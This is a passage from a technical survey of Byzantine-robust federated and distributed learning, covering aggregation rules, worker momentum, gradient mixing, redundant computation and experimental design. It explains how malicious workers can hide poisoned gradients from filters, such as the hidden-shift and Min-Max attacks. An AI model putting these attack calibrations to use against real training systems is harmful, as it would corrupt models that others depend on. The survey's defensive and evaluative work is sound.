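In the experiments without attackers, accuracy was 90.5 percent on MNIST and 69.6 percent on CIFAR-10, both within 0.6 points of the plain mean. The largest drops in recall were 4.5 points on MNIST and 2.6 points on CIFAR-10. With 15 attackers, the lowest accuracy across the three attacks was 90.5 percent on MNIST and 68.2 percent on CIFAR-10, compared with 89.2 and 54.8 percent for the best competing rule. The server used only 20 trusted images per class. Training on those images alone gave 23.4 percent on CIFAR-10, so they cannot fully explain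 the result.

The method has a limit like the one in the regression construction. Any n − 2f̂ honest workers must together hold examples of every class. If there are f̂ actual attackers, more than f̂ honest workers must hold each class. Two honest workers with 9s are enough if one of the ten workers is Byzantine, but not if two are.

The assumption about images may be harder to meet. If two hospitals' scanners produce different images of the same disease, an honest gradient can lie outside the subspace, and the projection removes the part that reflects the difference. Bao and He suggest treating each such source as a separate component, but the server would then need trusted samples from every component. With ten classes, the tolerance of −0.5 also makes the attackers' term in the error bound six times as large as a tolerance of zero would.

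### Learned weights for the survivors

Even a rule that deletes every attacker can leave an unbalanced group of workers. Suppose the server deletes two of the ten workers in the digit example, including one of the two with 9s. Only one of the eight remaining workers then holds 9s, so equal weights reduce the share of 9s from 20 to 12.5 percent. Giving that worker a weight of 0.2 would restore the share.

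*Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights* (Parsa, Daghestani and colleagues, 2025) introduces FedLAW, which learns the weights along with the model by minimising Σ wᵢLᵢ(θ) over both. The weights must add up to 1, at most s of them may be above zero, and none may exceed a cap t. If s = n − f̂ and t = 1/(n − f̂), FedLAW must discard f̂ workers and weight the rest equally, but a higher cap allows unequal weights.

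In each round, the server first takes a trial step with the current weights. The workers then return their losses ℓᵢ and new gradients at the trial point. With learning rate γ for the model and β for the weights, the server changes each weight to

wᵢ + β(γ⟨gᵢ, R′⟩ − ℓᵢ),

where R′ is the weighted average of the new gradients. It keeps the s largest values, adjusts them to satisfy the limits, and takes the real step with the new weights. A worker gains weight if its gradient agrees with the others and if it reports a low loss.

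Parsa and colleagues tested FedLAW with 200 workers, up to 40 percent of them malicious. On CIFAR-10, with moderately unequal data and false labels from 40 percent of the workers, FedLAW reached 70.5 percent accuracy, compared with 62.2 for Bulyan, the best alternative. With more unequal data and reversed gradients, it reached 59.4 percent, compared with 56.2 for the runner-up. Bulyan's guarantee holds only when less than a quarter of the workers are malicious. If Bulyan was the runner-up in both tests, neither compares FedLAW with a rule that has a guarantee at the share of attackers tested.

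The guarantee assumes that no false gradient is longer than the longest honest one, and the server clips gradients to approximate this condition. The method also needs two exchanges with the workers per update, although Parsa and colleagues report that faster progress partly makes up for this. They give a separate proof for the case where attackers lie about their losses as well as their gradients.

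It is less clear whether the method helps workers with rare data. For a fixed model, minimising Σ wᵢLᵢ(θ) over the weights puts the most weight on the workers with the lowest losses. If the model recognises 9s poorly, the two workers that hold them report high losses and may lose weight. Parsa and colleagues find that losses usually differ little between workers even when their data are very unequal, which would make this effect small. But they evaluate test accuracy and attacker detection, neither of which measures what happens to a rare class.

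Another approach, q-fair federated learning, gives workers with high losses more influence by scaling up their gradients, which makes these workers easier to mistake for attackers. In tests of this setting in *FUSE* (2026), a rule that screened gradients by length rejected 22 to 36 percent of submissions from the highest-loss fifth of honest workers, and up to 92 percent under the worst attack. It rejected 61 to 69 percent of the Byzantine submissions. The paper's own method, which largely ignores the effect of the scaling, rejected at most 9.7 percent of those honest submissions and at least 85.7 percent of the Byzantine ones.

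## Recovering lost accuracy with history, mixing and repeated computation

The robustness inequality limits a rule's error to κ times the spread of the honest gradients. The same rule can therefore lose less accuracy if the honest gradients are closer together before it is applied. To bring them closer, workers can average their own gradients over time, the server can average different workers' gradients before aggregating them, or several workers can compute gradients on the same data.

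### Worker momentum

With worker momentum, worker i keeps a running average mᵢ of its gradients and sends that instead of its newest gradient:

mᵢ ← βmᵢ + (1 − β)gᵢ.

A gradient from k rounds ago has weight (1 − β)βᵏ. If the noise is independent from round to round, the variance of the running average settles at

σ²(1 − β)²(1 + β² + β⁴ + …) = σ²(1 − β)/(1 + β).

At the common setting β = 0.9, the variance is σ²/19. Without momentum, each worker would need 19 times as many samples per round to send a vector with the same variance. Karimireddy and colleagues give a rougher reduction factor of 1 − β, or 1/10.

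With momentum at β = 0.9, the typical deviation of an honest worker shrinks by a factor of √19, or about 4.4, and attackers who hide inside the honest range must shrink their shift by the same factor. In the earlier Gaussian example, a hidden attack moved the trimmed mean by 0.31 standard deviations per round, or 31 over 100 rounds. Momentum reduces that total to about 7 in the same units. The random sampling errors still add up to about 3, because the weights that a gradient receives over all later rounds sum to 1.

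Each worker has to average its own gradients over time before sending them to the server. If the server averages its own outputs instead, the aggregation rule still receives widely scattered gradients, and malicious gradients are as hard to tell apart from honest ones as before.

Momentum needs no extra gradient computations, but it relies partly on older gradients. The average age of a gradient in mᵢ is β/(1 − β) rounds.

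| β | Variance of what a worker sends | Typical deviation | Average age |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | σ² | σ | 0 rounds |
| 0.9 | σ²/19 | 0.23σ | 9 rounds |
| 0.99 | σ²/199 | 0.07σ | 99 rounds |

The model moves between rounds, so mᵢ partly reflects gradients at points the model has already left. When workers share a data distribution, this offset is common to all the honest ones, so it shifts their average without widening their spread, and no aggregation rule can remove it. Karimireddy and colleagues control the offset by tying the length of the memory to the learning rate γ. They set 1 − β = 8Mγ, where M is the smoothness constant. The model moves about γ‖R‖ per round, so it moves about ‖R‖/(8M) over the 1/(1 − β) rounds that dominate the average. By smoothness, the gradient then changes by at most about ‖R‖/8.

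With this choice, they prove that the average squared gradient after T rounds is of order

σ · √((1/n + δ)/T),

where δ is the Byzantine share, and constants and faster-vanishing terms are left out. There is no persistent term, so the error can fall as low as desired. The attackers still slow training down. With 25 workers, five of them Byzantine, 1/n + δ is 0.24 instead of 0.04, which suggests about six times as many rounds for the same accuracy. The omitted constants are large, since the proven constant for centred clipping is 4,000.

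In experiments on CIFAR-10 with 25 workers, momentum generally made training faster and more accurate under every rule tested. Five workers were Byzantine in most tests, and 11 in the test of inner-product manipulation. Centred clipping did best in almost every test, and it nearly matched training without attackers against the hidden attack of Baruch and colleagues. The proof for clipping covers Byzantine shares only up to 10 percent, so it does not apply to these tests, where the shares were 20 and 44 percent.

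Momentum lowers the permitted aggregation error from κ(σ² + G²) to about κ(σ²/19 + G²). It does not reduce G², the term for differences between workers' data, which can be most of the total. As with larger mini-batches, less noise can also make an honest worker with a rare class stand out more clearly, so that the aggregation rule excludes it in every round.

### Why a server needs to remember who sent what

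Momentum also avoids the error floor described earlier. That floor applies to every algorithm whose output is unaffected by shuffling the gradients among the workers independently in each round. The median, the trimmed mean and Krum are such algorithms, as is centred clipping without momentum when it starts from the previous output.

In the earlier example, a fifth of the workers send a large value each round and the rest send 0. If the large value is ordinary noise from honest workers, different workers send it each round, but if it comes from Byzantine workers, the same ones send it every round. Shuffling hides this difference, so the algorithm must end with the same model in both cases, although the best model differs.

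A server that records which worker sent each value can separate the cases quickly. The chance that an honest worker sends the large value ten times in a row is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. Byzantine workers could imitate honest noise by sending the large value only a fifth of the time, but that would also cut their average effect to a fifth.

Karimireddy and colleagues' proof of the floor covers t rounds only if there are at least 4(1 + log t) Byzantine workers. For 1,000 rounds it requires at least 32, so it does not establish a floor for the systems of 10 to 25 workers common in experiments. Where the floor does apply, a server that remembers past rounds can avoid it only if the attackers stay the same. If different workers can turn Byzantine in every round, the floor holds for every algorithm, because past behaviour no longer identifies the attackers.

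### Reducing noise without stale gradients

A correction to momentum can remove much of the staleness. In momentum-based variance reduction, a worker computes two gradients on each new mini-batch, one at the current parameters θ and one at the previous parameters θ′, and updates

mᵢ ← gᵢ(θ) + β(mᵢ − gᵢ(θ′)).

The difference gᵢ(θ) − gᵢ(θ′) estimates how the gradient changed when the model moved, and it brings the old average up to date. Because both gradients use the same samples, most of their noise cancels. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that the average squared gradient then falls as T^(−2/3) instead of T^(−1/2). Making the average squared gradient ten times smaller therefore takes about 32 times as many rounds instead of 100, although each round requires twice the computation.

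SAGA, an older method of variance reduction, works on a fixed dataset. Each worker stores the last gradient it computed for every one of its samples. It draws a sample j and sends

new gradient of j − stored gradient of j + average of all stored gradients,

then replaces the stored gradient of j. Suppose a worker has three samples with stored gradients 1, 2 and 6, which average 3, and the model has since moved so that the current gradients are 1.1, 2.1 and 5.9. An ordinary stochastic gradient would be one of those three numbers, with a variance of 4.3. SAGA sends 3.1, 3.1 or 2.9, with a variance of 0.009. Both are right on average, since the true mean is 3.03.

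As the model converges, SAGA's stored gradients approach the current ones, so the noise goes to zero and attackers have less room to hide in it. Wu, Ling and colleagues combine SAGA with the geometric median for this reason. SAGA does not reduce the differences between the workers' local datasets, and it requires a lot of storage. A worker with 500 images and a model of a million parameters has to keep 500 million numbers, about 2 gigabytes at 32-bit precision. If the worker also randomly alters its images during training, the stored gradients no longer match the samples it draws.

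### Accumulating evidence before excluding a worker

The server can keep a running total of each worker's deviations from the others, instead of averaging recent gradients, and exclude a worker once its total becomes implausible. An honest worker's errors partly cancel, so its total after T rounds is typically about √T standard deviations, whereas a constant shift adds up in proportion to T. A Byzantine worker that shifts a coordinate by a tenth of a standard deviation is undetectable in one round, but after 2,500 rounds its total is 250 standard deviations, five times the typical honest total of 50. To avoid exclusion for the whole run, the attacker would have to keep its average shift on the order of 1/√T, which approaches zero as training gets longer.

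Karimireddy and colleagues trace this approach to Alistarh and colleagues' *Byzantine Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2018), which works for convex losses, and to an extension by Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2021) to non-convex losses. They object that the extension assumes a hard limit on the noise, which excludes even Gaussian noise, and they consider permanently excluding suspects very risky. The extension can instead clear its list of suspects at regular intervals, but the result then depends on the length of those intervals.

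The risk is greatest when honest workers hold different data. In the earlier example with ten workers and handwritten digits, the two workers with images of 9 differ from the honest average by 0.8 in every round. Their deviations never cancel, so a longer record makes the server more likely to exclude them. A trimmed mean might drop such a worker in one round and keep it in the next, but permanent exclusion discards all its later gradients. Momentum is less risky because the server never makes a final decision about which workers are honest.

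### Mixing gradients before aggregation

The server can also bring gradients closer together within a single round. In bucketing, a method by Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, the server randomly divides the gradients into small buckets, averages each bucket, and passes the averages to an aggregation rule. It draws new buckets every round, so an honest worker with unusual gradients shares a bucket with different workers over time. A Byzantine worker can still spoil its bucket's average. With 17 workers in pairs and one left over, four attackers can spoil four of the nine averages.

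Allouah and colleagues object that random groups reduce the spread only on average. In an unlucky round the honest buckets may differ a lot, even when workers send exact gradients. Their alternative, nearest-neighbour mixing, involves no chance:

1. For each gradient xᵢ, the server finds the n − f gradients closest to it, counting xᵢ itself.
2. It replaces xᵢ with their average, yᵢ.
3. It applies an ordinary aggregation rule to y₁, …, yₙ.

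With 20 workers and f = 4, every yᵢ averages 16 gradients, and any two of these groups share at least 12 members. The mixed gradients therefore resemble each other more than the originals do. The server must compute the distances between all pairs of gradients, so the work grows with dn², as with Krum.

A short calculation gives the guarantee. Let S be the honest group of n − f workers and x̄ its mean. For an honest worker i, yᵢ differs from x̄ only because some Byzantine neighbours have taken the places of honest gradients. There are at most f such replacements. Each replacement is at least as close to xᵢ as the honest gradient it displaced, so the two are at most twice the displaced gradient's distance from xᵢ apart. Adding up the replacements gives

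‖yᵢ − x̄‖² ≤ (4f/(n − f)²) · Σ ‖xⱼ − xᵢ‖², where the sum runs over the honest workers j.

The average squared distance between two honest gradients is twice their spread around the mean. Averaging over all honest i therefore gives

average of ‖yᵢ − x̄‖² ≤ (8f/(n − f)) · honest spread.

The left side contains both the spread of the mixed gradients and the squared distance of their mean from x̄. The aggregation rule adds a squared error of at most κ times the mixed spread, and combining the two errors costs a factor of at most κ + 1. Mixing followed by an (f, κ)-robust rule is therefore (f, κ′)-robust with

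κ′ ≤ 8f(κ + 1)/(n − f).

The bound after mixing can fall below κ only if fewer than a ninth of the workers are Byzantine (8f < n − f). For Krum with n = 100 workers, of which f = 2 are Byzantine, mixing lowers the proven κ from 6.1 to 1.2. With n = 20 and f = 4, mixing raises it from 8 to 18. These values are upper limits, so the error itself does not necessarily rise when the bound does.

Experimental results were much better than the bound. Allouah and colleagues trained a network on MNIST with 17 workers, four of them Byzantine, and very unequal data (α = 0.1). For Krum at these settings, the guarantee worsens from about 9 to about 24. The table gives each method's accuracy under whichever of five attacks lowered it most, averaged over five runs.

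| Rule | No mixing | Bucketing | Nearest-neighbour mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 10.2% | 36.1% | 70.1% |
| Geometric median | 57.9% | 39.8% | 75.3% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 19.5% | 42.8% | 75.2% |
| Trimmed mean | 27.5% | 42.8% | 79.0% |

The best combination was still 19 points short of the 98.0 percent that the plain mean reached without attackers. All the runs used worker momentum with β = 0.9, so mixing recovered accuracy that momentum alone had not. The scores are the highest reached during training, so a server that stops at a fixed round may do worse. The median and the trimmed mean have the same score after bucketing because deleting four of the nine buckets at each end leaves only the middle one.

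Mixing did not help against every attack. Under Baruch and colleagues' hidden attack, nearest-neighbour mixing lowered the geometric median's accuracy from 92.0 to 81.3 percent. This may be because attackers' gradients close to the honest average become neighbours of nearly all the others, so their shift enters nearly every mixed gradient. The geometric median still gained overall because its weakest result, under an attack that reverses the gradients' signs, rose from 57.9 to 86.3 percent.

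On CIFAR-10 with two attackers among 17 workers, nearest-neighbour mixing also did much better than bucketing under the hidden attack. With moderately unequal data, bucketing followed by either median ended near 10 percent accuracy, the level of random guessing. Two of 17 is just above a ninth, so the CIFAR-10 tests, like the MNIST tests, fall outside the range where the bound guarantees any improvement.

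Part of the explanation may be ordinary noise, which the worst-case bound does not account for. With 20 honest workers and evenly spread noise in many dimensions, mixing with f̂ = 4 lowers Krum's variance from σ² to about σ²/16, because Krum then returns an average of 16 gradients. Krum then needs mini-batches of about 40, instead of 640 without mixing, to match the variance of the plain mean with mini-batches of 32.

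Mixing helps a rare class less. In the digit example, the two workers with images of 9 send u − 1, the other eight send u, and the honest average is u − 0.2. The table shows how far below u the output lies if the server sets f̂ = 1. For bucketing, it gives the average over random pairings.

| Rule | No mixing | Bucketing in pairs | Nearest-neighbour mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 0 | 0 | 0.11 |
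| Coordinate-wise median | 0 | 0 | 0.11 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.125 | 0.148 | 0.125 |

With f̂ = 1, nearest-neighbour mixing lets models trained with Krum or the median learn something about 9s, because each ordinary worker's nine nearest gradients must include one from a worker with 9s. With f̂ = 2, each ordinary worker's eight nearest gradients are identical, and all the combinations return u. Mixing cannot prevent this, because a rule that must tolerate two attackers has to be able to ignore two honest workers.

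### Giving the same data to several workers

If the server controls the data, it can assign the same gradient to several workers and compare their answers. *DRACO* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2018) uses this to recover exactly the sum that the server would have received without attackers. Suppose two of 20 workers are Byzantine. The server forms four groups of five and gives each group five mini-batches. Every worker in a group computes all five gradients and sends their sum. Honest members of a group send identical vectors, so the server takes a majority vote in each group and adds the four winning vectors. The total is correct even if both attackers are in the same group, because the three honest workers there outvote them.

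The server loses no honest gradient and also recovers the gradients for the data assigned to the attackers, so any convergence proof for training without attackers applies unchanged. But each worker computes five gradients instead of one. Chen and colleagues prove that exact recovery despite any f attackers requires workers to compute each gradient an average of at least 2f + 1 times. If only 2f workers computed a gradient, f Byzantine workers could all report the same false value, and the server could not tell it from the true value reported by the other f.

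To tolerate four attackers, DRACO must compute each gradient nine times, whereas 25 percent more samples were enough to offset the noise that Multi-Krum, with m = 16, added when all 20 workers were honest. Redundancy on this scale is therefore an inefficient way to remove noise, and it makes more sense as protection against the bias that attackers cause. It can still take less time than a slow aggregation rule. Chen and colleagues report that DRACO trained from several times to orders of magnitude faster than methods based on the geometric median, which the server can take longer to compute than the workers take to compute the gradients.

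Fewer copies can be enough if the server accepts some errors. *ByzShield* (Konstantinidis and Ramamoorthy, 2020) uses votes to correct most of the gradients, then takes the coordinate-wise median of the winning gradients. It assumes that attackers know which worker has which task and can choose to control the workers that would do the most damage. Fixed groups are weak against such attackers, because two Byzantine workers in a group of three control everything the group computes.

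ByzShield spreads the tasks so that any two workers have at most one in common. In one design with 15 workers, the server divides a batch into 25 portions and labels them (i, j), with i and j from 0 to 4. It labels the workers (a, z), with a from 1 to 3 and z from 0 to 4, and worker (a, z) receives the portions for which

a·i + j leaves remainder z when divided by 5.

Each worker receives five of the 25 portions, and three workers compute each portion. Two workers with different values of a share exactly one portion, because two such equations have a single solution, and workers with the same a share none. Two attackers can therefore form a majority on at most one portion. The table shows the largest share of gradients that attackers can corrupt.

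| Byzantine workers out of 15 | No redundancy | Fixed groups of three | ByzShield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 13% | 20% | 4% |
| 3 | 20% | 20% | 12% |
| 4 | 27% | 40% | 20% |
| 5 | 33% | 40% | 32% |
| 6 | 40% | 60% | 48% |
| 7 | 47% | 60% | 56% |

With six or more attackers, ByzShield leaves the server with more corrupted gradients than if each worker had computed its own. This happens because the attackers hold two of the three copies of many portions, so the vote discards the correct copy. With seven attackers, corrupted gradients outnumber correct ones, and the median taken after the vote can fail.

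In tests of ByzShield on CIFAR-10 with 25 workers and five copies of each gradient, three attackers could corrupt 4 percent of the gradients and five could corrupt 8 percent. Under the hidden attack, Konstantinidis and Ramamoorthy report accuracy at least 20 percent higher than with the plain median or with DETOX, an earlier system that combines fixed groups with a robust rule. With three attackers, training took 10.81 hours, versus 3.14 for the median and 4 for DETOX. Most of the additional time probably comes from communication, since workers in both ByzShield and DETOX process five times as many samples as under the plain median, but ByzShield's workers send five gradients per round and DETOX's send one.

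The plain median did not use this extra computation. If its workers had used five times as many samples in larger mini-batches, their noise would have fallen by a factor of √5, leaving the attackers less noise to hide in. Some of the 20 percent might therefore be achievable without overlapping tasks.

Overlapping tasks can also expose attackers. If two workers return different vectors for the same task, at least one of them is Byzantine. Aspis, a later system from Konstantinidis and Ramamoorthy, compares workers on the tasks they share and looks for a large group whose members agree on all of them. The honest workers always form such a group. Attackers can avoid exposure by contradicting few honest workers, but that also limits which votes they can win.

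### Approximate recovery with fewer copies

Some redundancy helps even if no two workers have exactly the same data and the server holds no votes. In a method by Li, Xiao and Skoglund (2025), in *Coded Robust Aggregation for Distributed Learning under Byzantine Attacks*, the server divides the data into subsets and gives each worker several of them, with a similar overlap between any two workers. Worker i sends one vector,

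Σ (gradient on subset k)/dₖ, summed over its subsets, where dₖ is the number of workers that hold subset k.

If all workers are honest, these vectors add up to the gradient over all the data. Workers share subsets, so their vectors are also more alike, which leaves less disagreement that a robust rule could wrongly treat as a sign of an attack.

In the digit example, suppose the server can move images between the ten workers. It gives each worker five of the ten original datasets, chosen so that two workers hold no 9s, six hold one dataset of 9s and two hold both. Each worker then sends an average over its data, which is u, u − 0.2 or u − 0.4. The median is u − 0.2, which equals the honest average, whereas without redundancy it was u. The spread falls from 0.16 to 0.016. Each worker does five times the work, unless it draws a smaller sample from each dataset.

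Li and colleagues prove that the remaining error shrinks as workers hold more of the data, and that it disappears when everyone holds all of it. If p is the share of the data that each worker holds and C is a constant for the aggregation rule, their limit on the squared gradient after a long run is proportional to

√2·C(1 − p) / (1 − 2√2·C(1 − p)).

The denominator has to be positive. When a tenth of the workers are Byzantine, C is about 0.53 for the trimmed mean, so p must exceed one third.

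The experiments used much smaller shares of the data than the proof requires. In a regression with 1,000 subsets and 100 workers, ten of them Byzantine, each worker held 40 subsets (4 percent of the data) instead of the 10 it would have held without redundancy. With the coordinate-wise median, the training loss fell nearly as fast as it did without attackers, a result the proof does not explain. An earlier method that recovers the gradient exactly would need 110 subsets per worker, plus extra computation and messages at the server.

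In the same regression with 20 Byzantine workers, the method outperformed averaging only the honest workers' gradients, with every attacker's identity given to the server. That average lost the data assigned to the attackers, while the redundant assignment left copies with honest workers. On MNIST, with 100 workers, a fifth of them Byzantine, and images of only one digit in each subset, the median without redundancy did worse than the plain mean. The median with ten subsets per worker did better than both. These tests used only sign-flipping attacks, which are easier to detect than a shift within the range of honest gradients.

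The attackers' identities changed at random in every round, so long records of individual workers could not have helped the server. Redundant computation still helped because it reduces disagreement within a round. The table compares the overhead of the methods that repeat computation.

| Method | Gradient computations, relative to no redundancy | Accuracy recovered |
|---|---|---|
| DRACO | 2f + 1 times, so 5 for two attackers and 9 for four | all of it, whatever the attack |
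| ByzShield, 25 workers, three attackers | 5 times, with 3.4 times the training time of the median | at least 20 percent over the median under the hidden attack |
| Coded robust aggregation, 100 workers, ten attackers | 4 times | nearly all of it in a regression under sign-flipping |

### When the data cannot move

All these methods require the server to have permission to decide who holds which data. Karimireddy and colleagues consider them suitable for a data centre, where one organisation controls the machines, but not for federated learning. A hospital cannot send its patients' records to other hospitals to have its gradients checked, and a phone's photographs are supposed to stay on the phone. Without a second copy of the data, nobody can verify whether an unusual gradient comes from unusual data or from an attacker.

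The restriction matters most for the accuracy lost to unequal data. A server that is allowed to copy data between workers is usually also allowed to shuffle it, which gives all workers nearly the same mix of classes at no extra computation per round. It can also keep some samples as a trusted reference. In a data centre, redundancy therefore mainly adds protection against hidden attackers and a way to recover data assigned to Byzantine machines. In a federation of hospitals or phones, where honest gradients differ most, the server has to rely on momentum, variance reduction and mixing. None of these can restore a rare class that the aggregation rule must be able to ignore.

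## Measuring the trade-off in training experiments

When a model trained under attack scores badly, the attackers contributed no useful data, the aggregation rule discarded honest gradients, and some false gradients probably got through. The score combines these losses, so to separate them an experimenter has to train the same model several times and change one thing at a time.

### Four training runs

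| Run | Workers | What the server computes |
|---|---|---|
| A | n honest | plain mean |
| B | n − f honest | plain mean |
| C | n honest | robust rule, with f̂ at its usual setting |
| D | n − f honest, f Byzantine | the same rule, under the attack that lowers its accuracy most |

Run B is possible only in a simulation, where the experimenter knows which workers are Byzantine and can leave them out.

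The difference A − C is the accuracy lost to the protection when nobody attacks. A − B is the accuracy lost because f workers' data are missing. B − D is the accuracy lost to the rule's errors under attack, both the honest gradients it loses and the false ones it lets through. A rule that returned the honest average in every round would make B and D equal.

*Byzantine-robust Federated Learning through Collaborative Malicious Gradient Filtering* (2021), which introduces a rule called SignGuard, defines the impact of an attack as A − D. This difference combines the effect of the missing data with the effect of the rule's errors, so it would usually be above zero even with a perfect filter.

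C − D can be negative, so it does not reliably measure the damage done by the attack. In the earlier CIFAR-10 experiment with very unequal data, the trimmed mean scored six points higher with four attackers than with none.

The SignGuard paper also gives a limit on how much the missing data can matter. For this calculation only, let ∇F be the average expected gradient of all n workers, including those that later turn Byzantine, and suppose that each worker's expected gradient lies within G of it. The n deviations from ∇F add up to zero, so the honest workers' deviations must balance those of the f missing workers, which add up to at most fG. Dividing by n − f and adding the sampling noise gives

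E‖honest average − ∇F‖² ≤ f²G²/(n − f)² + σ²/(n − f).

With 10 of 50 workers missing, the offset is at most G/4, and the noise variance rises from σ²/50 to σ²/40. If all workers have the same data distribution, only the noise variance rises.

The subtraction works only if the runs otherwise match. In *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (2020), for example, the attack-free tests used 24 workers and 4,500 iterations, while a typical test under attack used 25 workers, five of them Byzantine, and 600 iterations. Each design is reasonable for its own purpose, but subtracting one accuracy from the other would mix the effect of the attack with the effect of shorter training.

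Run C also needs a realistic f̂. If the experimenter sets f̂ to the true number of attackers, which is zero in this run, the trimmed mean becomes the plain mean and A − C is zero by construction.

### Measurements within a round

Final accuracy does not show how a rule failed. In a simulation, the experimenter can compute the honest average in every round and record the aggregation error. Dividing that error by the spread of the honest gradients gives the smallest κ that holds for that round, which may be far below the rule's worst-case κ.

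To separate bias from variance, the experimenter can pause training at some θ, redraw the mini-batches many times and apply the rule to each draw. The outputs' average minus the true gradient estimates the bias, and their scatter estimates the variance. This takes extra computation, but a few checkpoints may be enough.

For rules that delete whole gradients, two further numbers are useful: the share of honest gradients discarded and the share of false ones kept. SignGuard makes a good example because the number it deletes varies from round to round. The server applies two filters:

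1. It computes the median length of the gradients and rejects any gradient shorter than 0.1 times or longer than 3 times that median.
2. It picks a random tenth of the coordinates, counts the positive, zero and negative values in each gradient, groups gradients with similar counts, and keeps the largest group.

SignGuard then averages the gradients that pass both filters, after shortening any longer than the median. The server does not need f̂. The paper reports the average selection rates of honest and Byzantine gradients over training on CIFAR-10. It says that SignGuard inevitably excludes some honest gradients, and will probably exclude more when workers hold different data.

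Suppose such a filter keeps 36 of 40 honest gradients and 1 of 10 false ones. It has discarded 10 percent of the honest gradients and kept 10 percent of the false ones, and the one false gradient it kept makes up 1/37, or 2.7 percent, of the average. The discard rate for honest gradients is the same whether the filter excludes each honest worker in one round out of ten or the same four workers in every round, but excluding the same four does far more harm. Experimenters should therefore record the rate for each worker separately.

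For the trimmed mean, the discard rate has to be an average over coordinates. The geometric median and clipping discard nothing, so aggregation error is the better measure for them.

### The MNIST experiments of 2018

Yin and colleagues ran an early and influential set of experiments that compared fewer runs. They divided the 60,000 MNIST training images equally among the workers. In the first two experiments, the Byzantine workers replaced every label y with 9 − y and otherwise followed the protocol. In the third, each worker trained a complete model on its own data, the server combined the finished models once, and the Byzantine worker used random labels. The table below gives test accuracy in percent.

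| Model | Workers (Byzantine) | Mean, no attack | Mean | Median | Trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 10 (1) | 94.3 | 77.3 | 87.4 | 90.7 |
| Logistic regression | 40 (2) | 88.0 | 76.8 | 87.2 | 86.9 |
| Logistic regression, combined once | 10 (1) | 91.8 | 83.7 | 89.0 | – |

The median and the trimmed mean both recovered most of the accuracy that the plain mean lost. But Yin and colleagues ran them only under attack, so the comparison includes runs A and D but not B and C. The trimmed mean's shortfall of 3.6 points on the convolutional network may come from the missing tenth of the data, from trimming honest values, or from false values that trimming left in.

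The two baseline logistic regressions used the same images and faced no attack, yet their accuracies differ by 3.8 points. The run that scored 88.0 percent had probably not converged. Each robust rule differs from the baseline in the same row by only about one point.

The later SignGuard experiments repeated the 9 − y attack on MNIST with 10 of 50 workers Byzantine, twice the earlier share, with almost the opposite result. The plain mean fell only from 99.2 to 99.1 percent, while the trimmed mean reached 95.3 and the median 93.8. Training length may explain much of the difference. Even with a fifth of the images mislabelled, most images of each digit have the correct label, so a network trained for long enough can still rank the right digit first. The SignGuard figures are also the highest accuracies reached during training, whereas Yin and colleagues report final ones.

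### Eight attacks on the same rules

*Byzantine-robust Federated Learning through Collaborative Malicious Gradient Filtering* includes runs A, C and D for many rules. In its experiments, 50 workers with identically distributed data trained ResNet-18, an 18-layer image-recognition network, on CIFAR-10. Ten of the workers were Byzantine in the attacked runs. The next table gives the highest accuracy reached during training, in percent. The third column shows the worst result when attackers sent random vectors, added noise to honest gradients, or used false labels, and the last column shows the worst over all eight attacks. The DnC filter deletes gradients that lie far out along the direction of greatest variance.

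| Rule | No attack | Worst of three simple attacks | Worst of eight attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 93.2 | 44.5 | 17.2 |
| Trimmed mean | 93.2 | 85.2 | 23.4 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 74.2 | 68.3 | 20.5 |
| Geometric median | 65.6 | 69.4 | 23.6 |
| Multi-Krum | 93.1 | 92.3 | 21.2 |
| Bulyan | 92.8 | 91.9 | 29.9 |
| DnC | 92.7 | 88.0 | 35.4 |
| SignGuard | 93.0 | 92.3 | 88.6 |

With only the three simple attacks, Multi-Krum would have appeared to lose almost no accuracy, with an A − D of 0.9 points. With all eight, A − D is 72 points. The attack that hurts it most, Min-Max, creates a false gradient by shifting the honest average as far as possible while keeping the result no further from any honest gradient than the two most distant honest gradients are from each other. A distance-based rule is therefore unlikely to delete it.

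The worst attack differs from rule to rule. Min-Max was worst for the coordinate-wise median and Bulyan, and the related Min-Sum attack was worst for the trimmed mean and DnC. The geometric median was most vulnerable to the hidden attack of Baruch and colleagues, and SignGuard to simple sign reversal. Testing all rules against a single attack would have favoured the rules it was less effective against.

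In the no-attack column, the geometric median unexpectedly lost 27.5 points, although all workers were honest and drew from the same distribution. Its variance should be close to the plain mean's if the noise is spread evenly over many directions, and in Bao and He's attack-free CIFAR-10 test it lost only 0.3 points despite very unequal data. The loss could come from concentrated or skewed noise, a poor numerical approximation of the median, or a learning rate that suits only the mean. Final accuracy can't distinguish between these causes, but measuring the aggregation error in each round would help.

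Some of the differences may also be due to chance. The geometric median scored four to five points higher under each of the three simple attacks than under no attack, and the results table includes no measure of spread across repeated runs.

Testing only on an easy dataset such as MNIST would understate these losses. Without attackers, the coordinate-wise median lowered accuracy by 1.8 points on MNIST, 8.7 on Fashion-MNIST and 19.0 on CIFAR-10.

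### How strong the attack is

Two papers can test the same attack at very different strengths. In the hidden attack of Baruch and colleagues, the attackers shift each coordinate by z standard deviations of the honest values. The bucketing experiments used z ≈ 0.25, the SignGuard experiments used 0.3, and a 2026 study discussed below used 1.

The value 0.25 comes from a formula in the original attack. A majority of 25 workers is 13, so five attackers need eight honest workers whose values lie further from the mean than theirs, on the same side. Eight is 40 percent of the 20 honest workers, and 40 percent of Gaussian values lie more than 0.25 standard deviations above the mean. The formula assumes that the honest values are Gaussian and that the attackers' best strategy is to stay inside a majority, but either assumption may be false for a particular aggregation rule.

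Gaucher and colleagues instead search over the scale of each attack and use the most damaging scale. This is closer to what run D requires, although the result still depends on which types of attack the experimenter tries. Accuracy under the tested attacks is at best an upper limit on accuracy under the worst possible attack.

Attackers can hide larger shifts when workers hold different data. If mini-batch noise has variance 1 in some coordinate and differences between workers' data add another 3, the honest standard deviation doubles, and so does the shift that attackers can hide at a fixed z. *Stress-Testing Byzantine Defenses under Data Heterogeneity*, a NeurIPS 2025 workshop paper, recalibrates the hidden attack and inner-product manipulation to this larger variance. Both attacks became significantly more effective and often did more damage than Min-Max and Min-Sum. The paper concludes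 that existing defences can degrade dramatically and that weak threat models may give a false sense of security. Robustness claims based on the original calibration are therefore likely to be too optimistic when workers' data differ.

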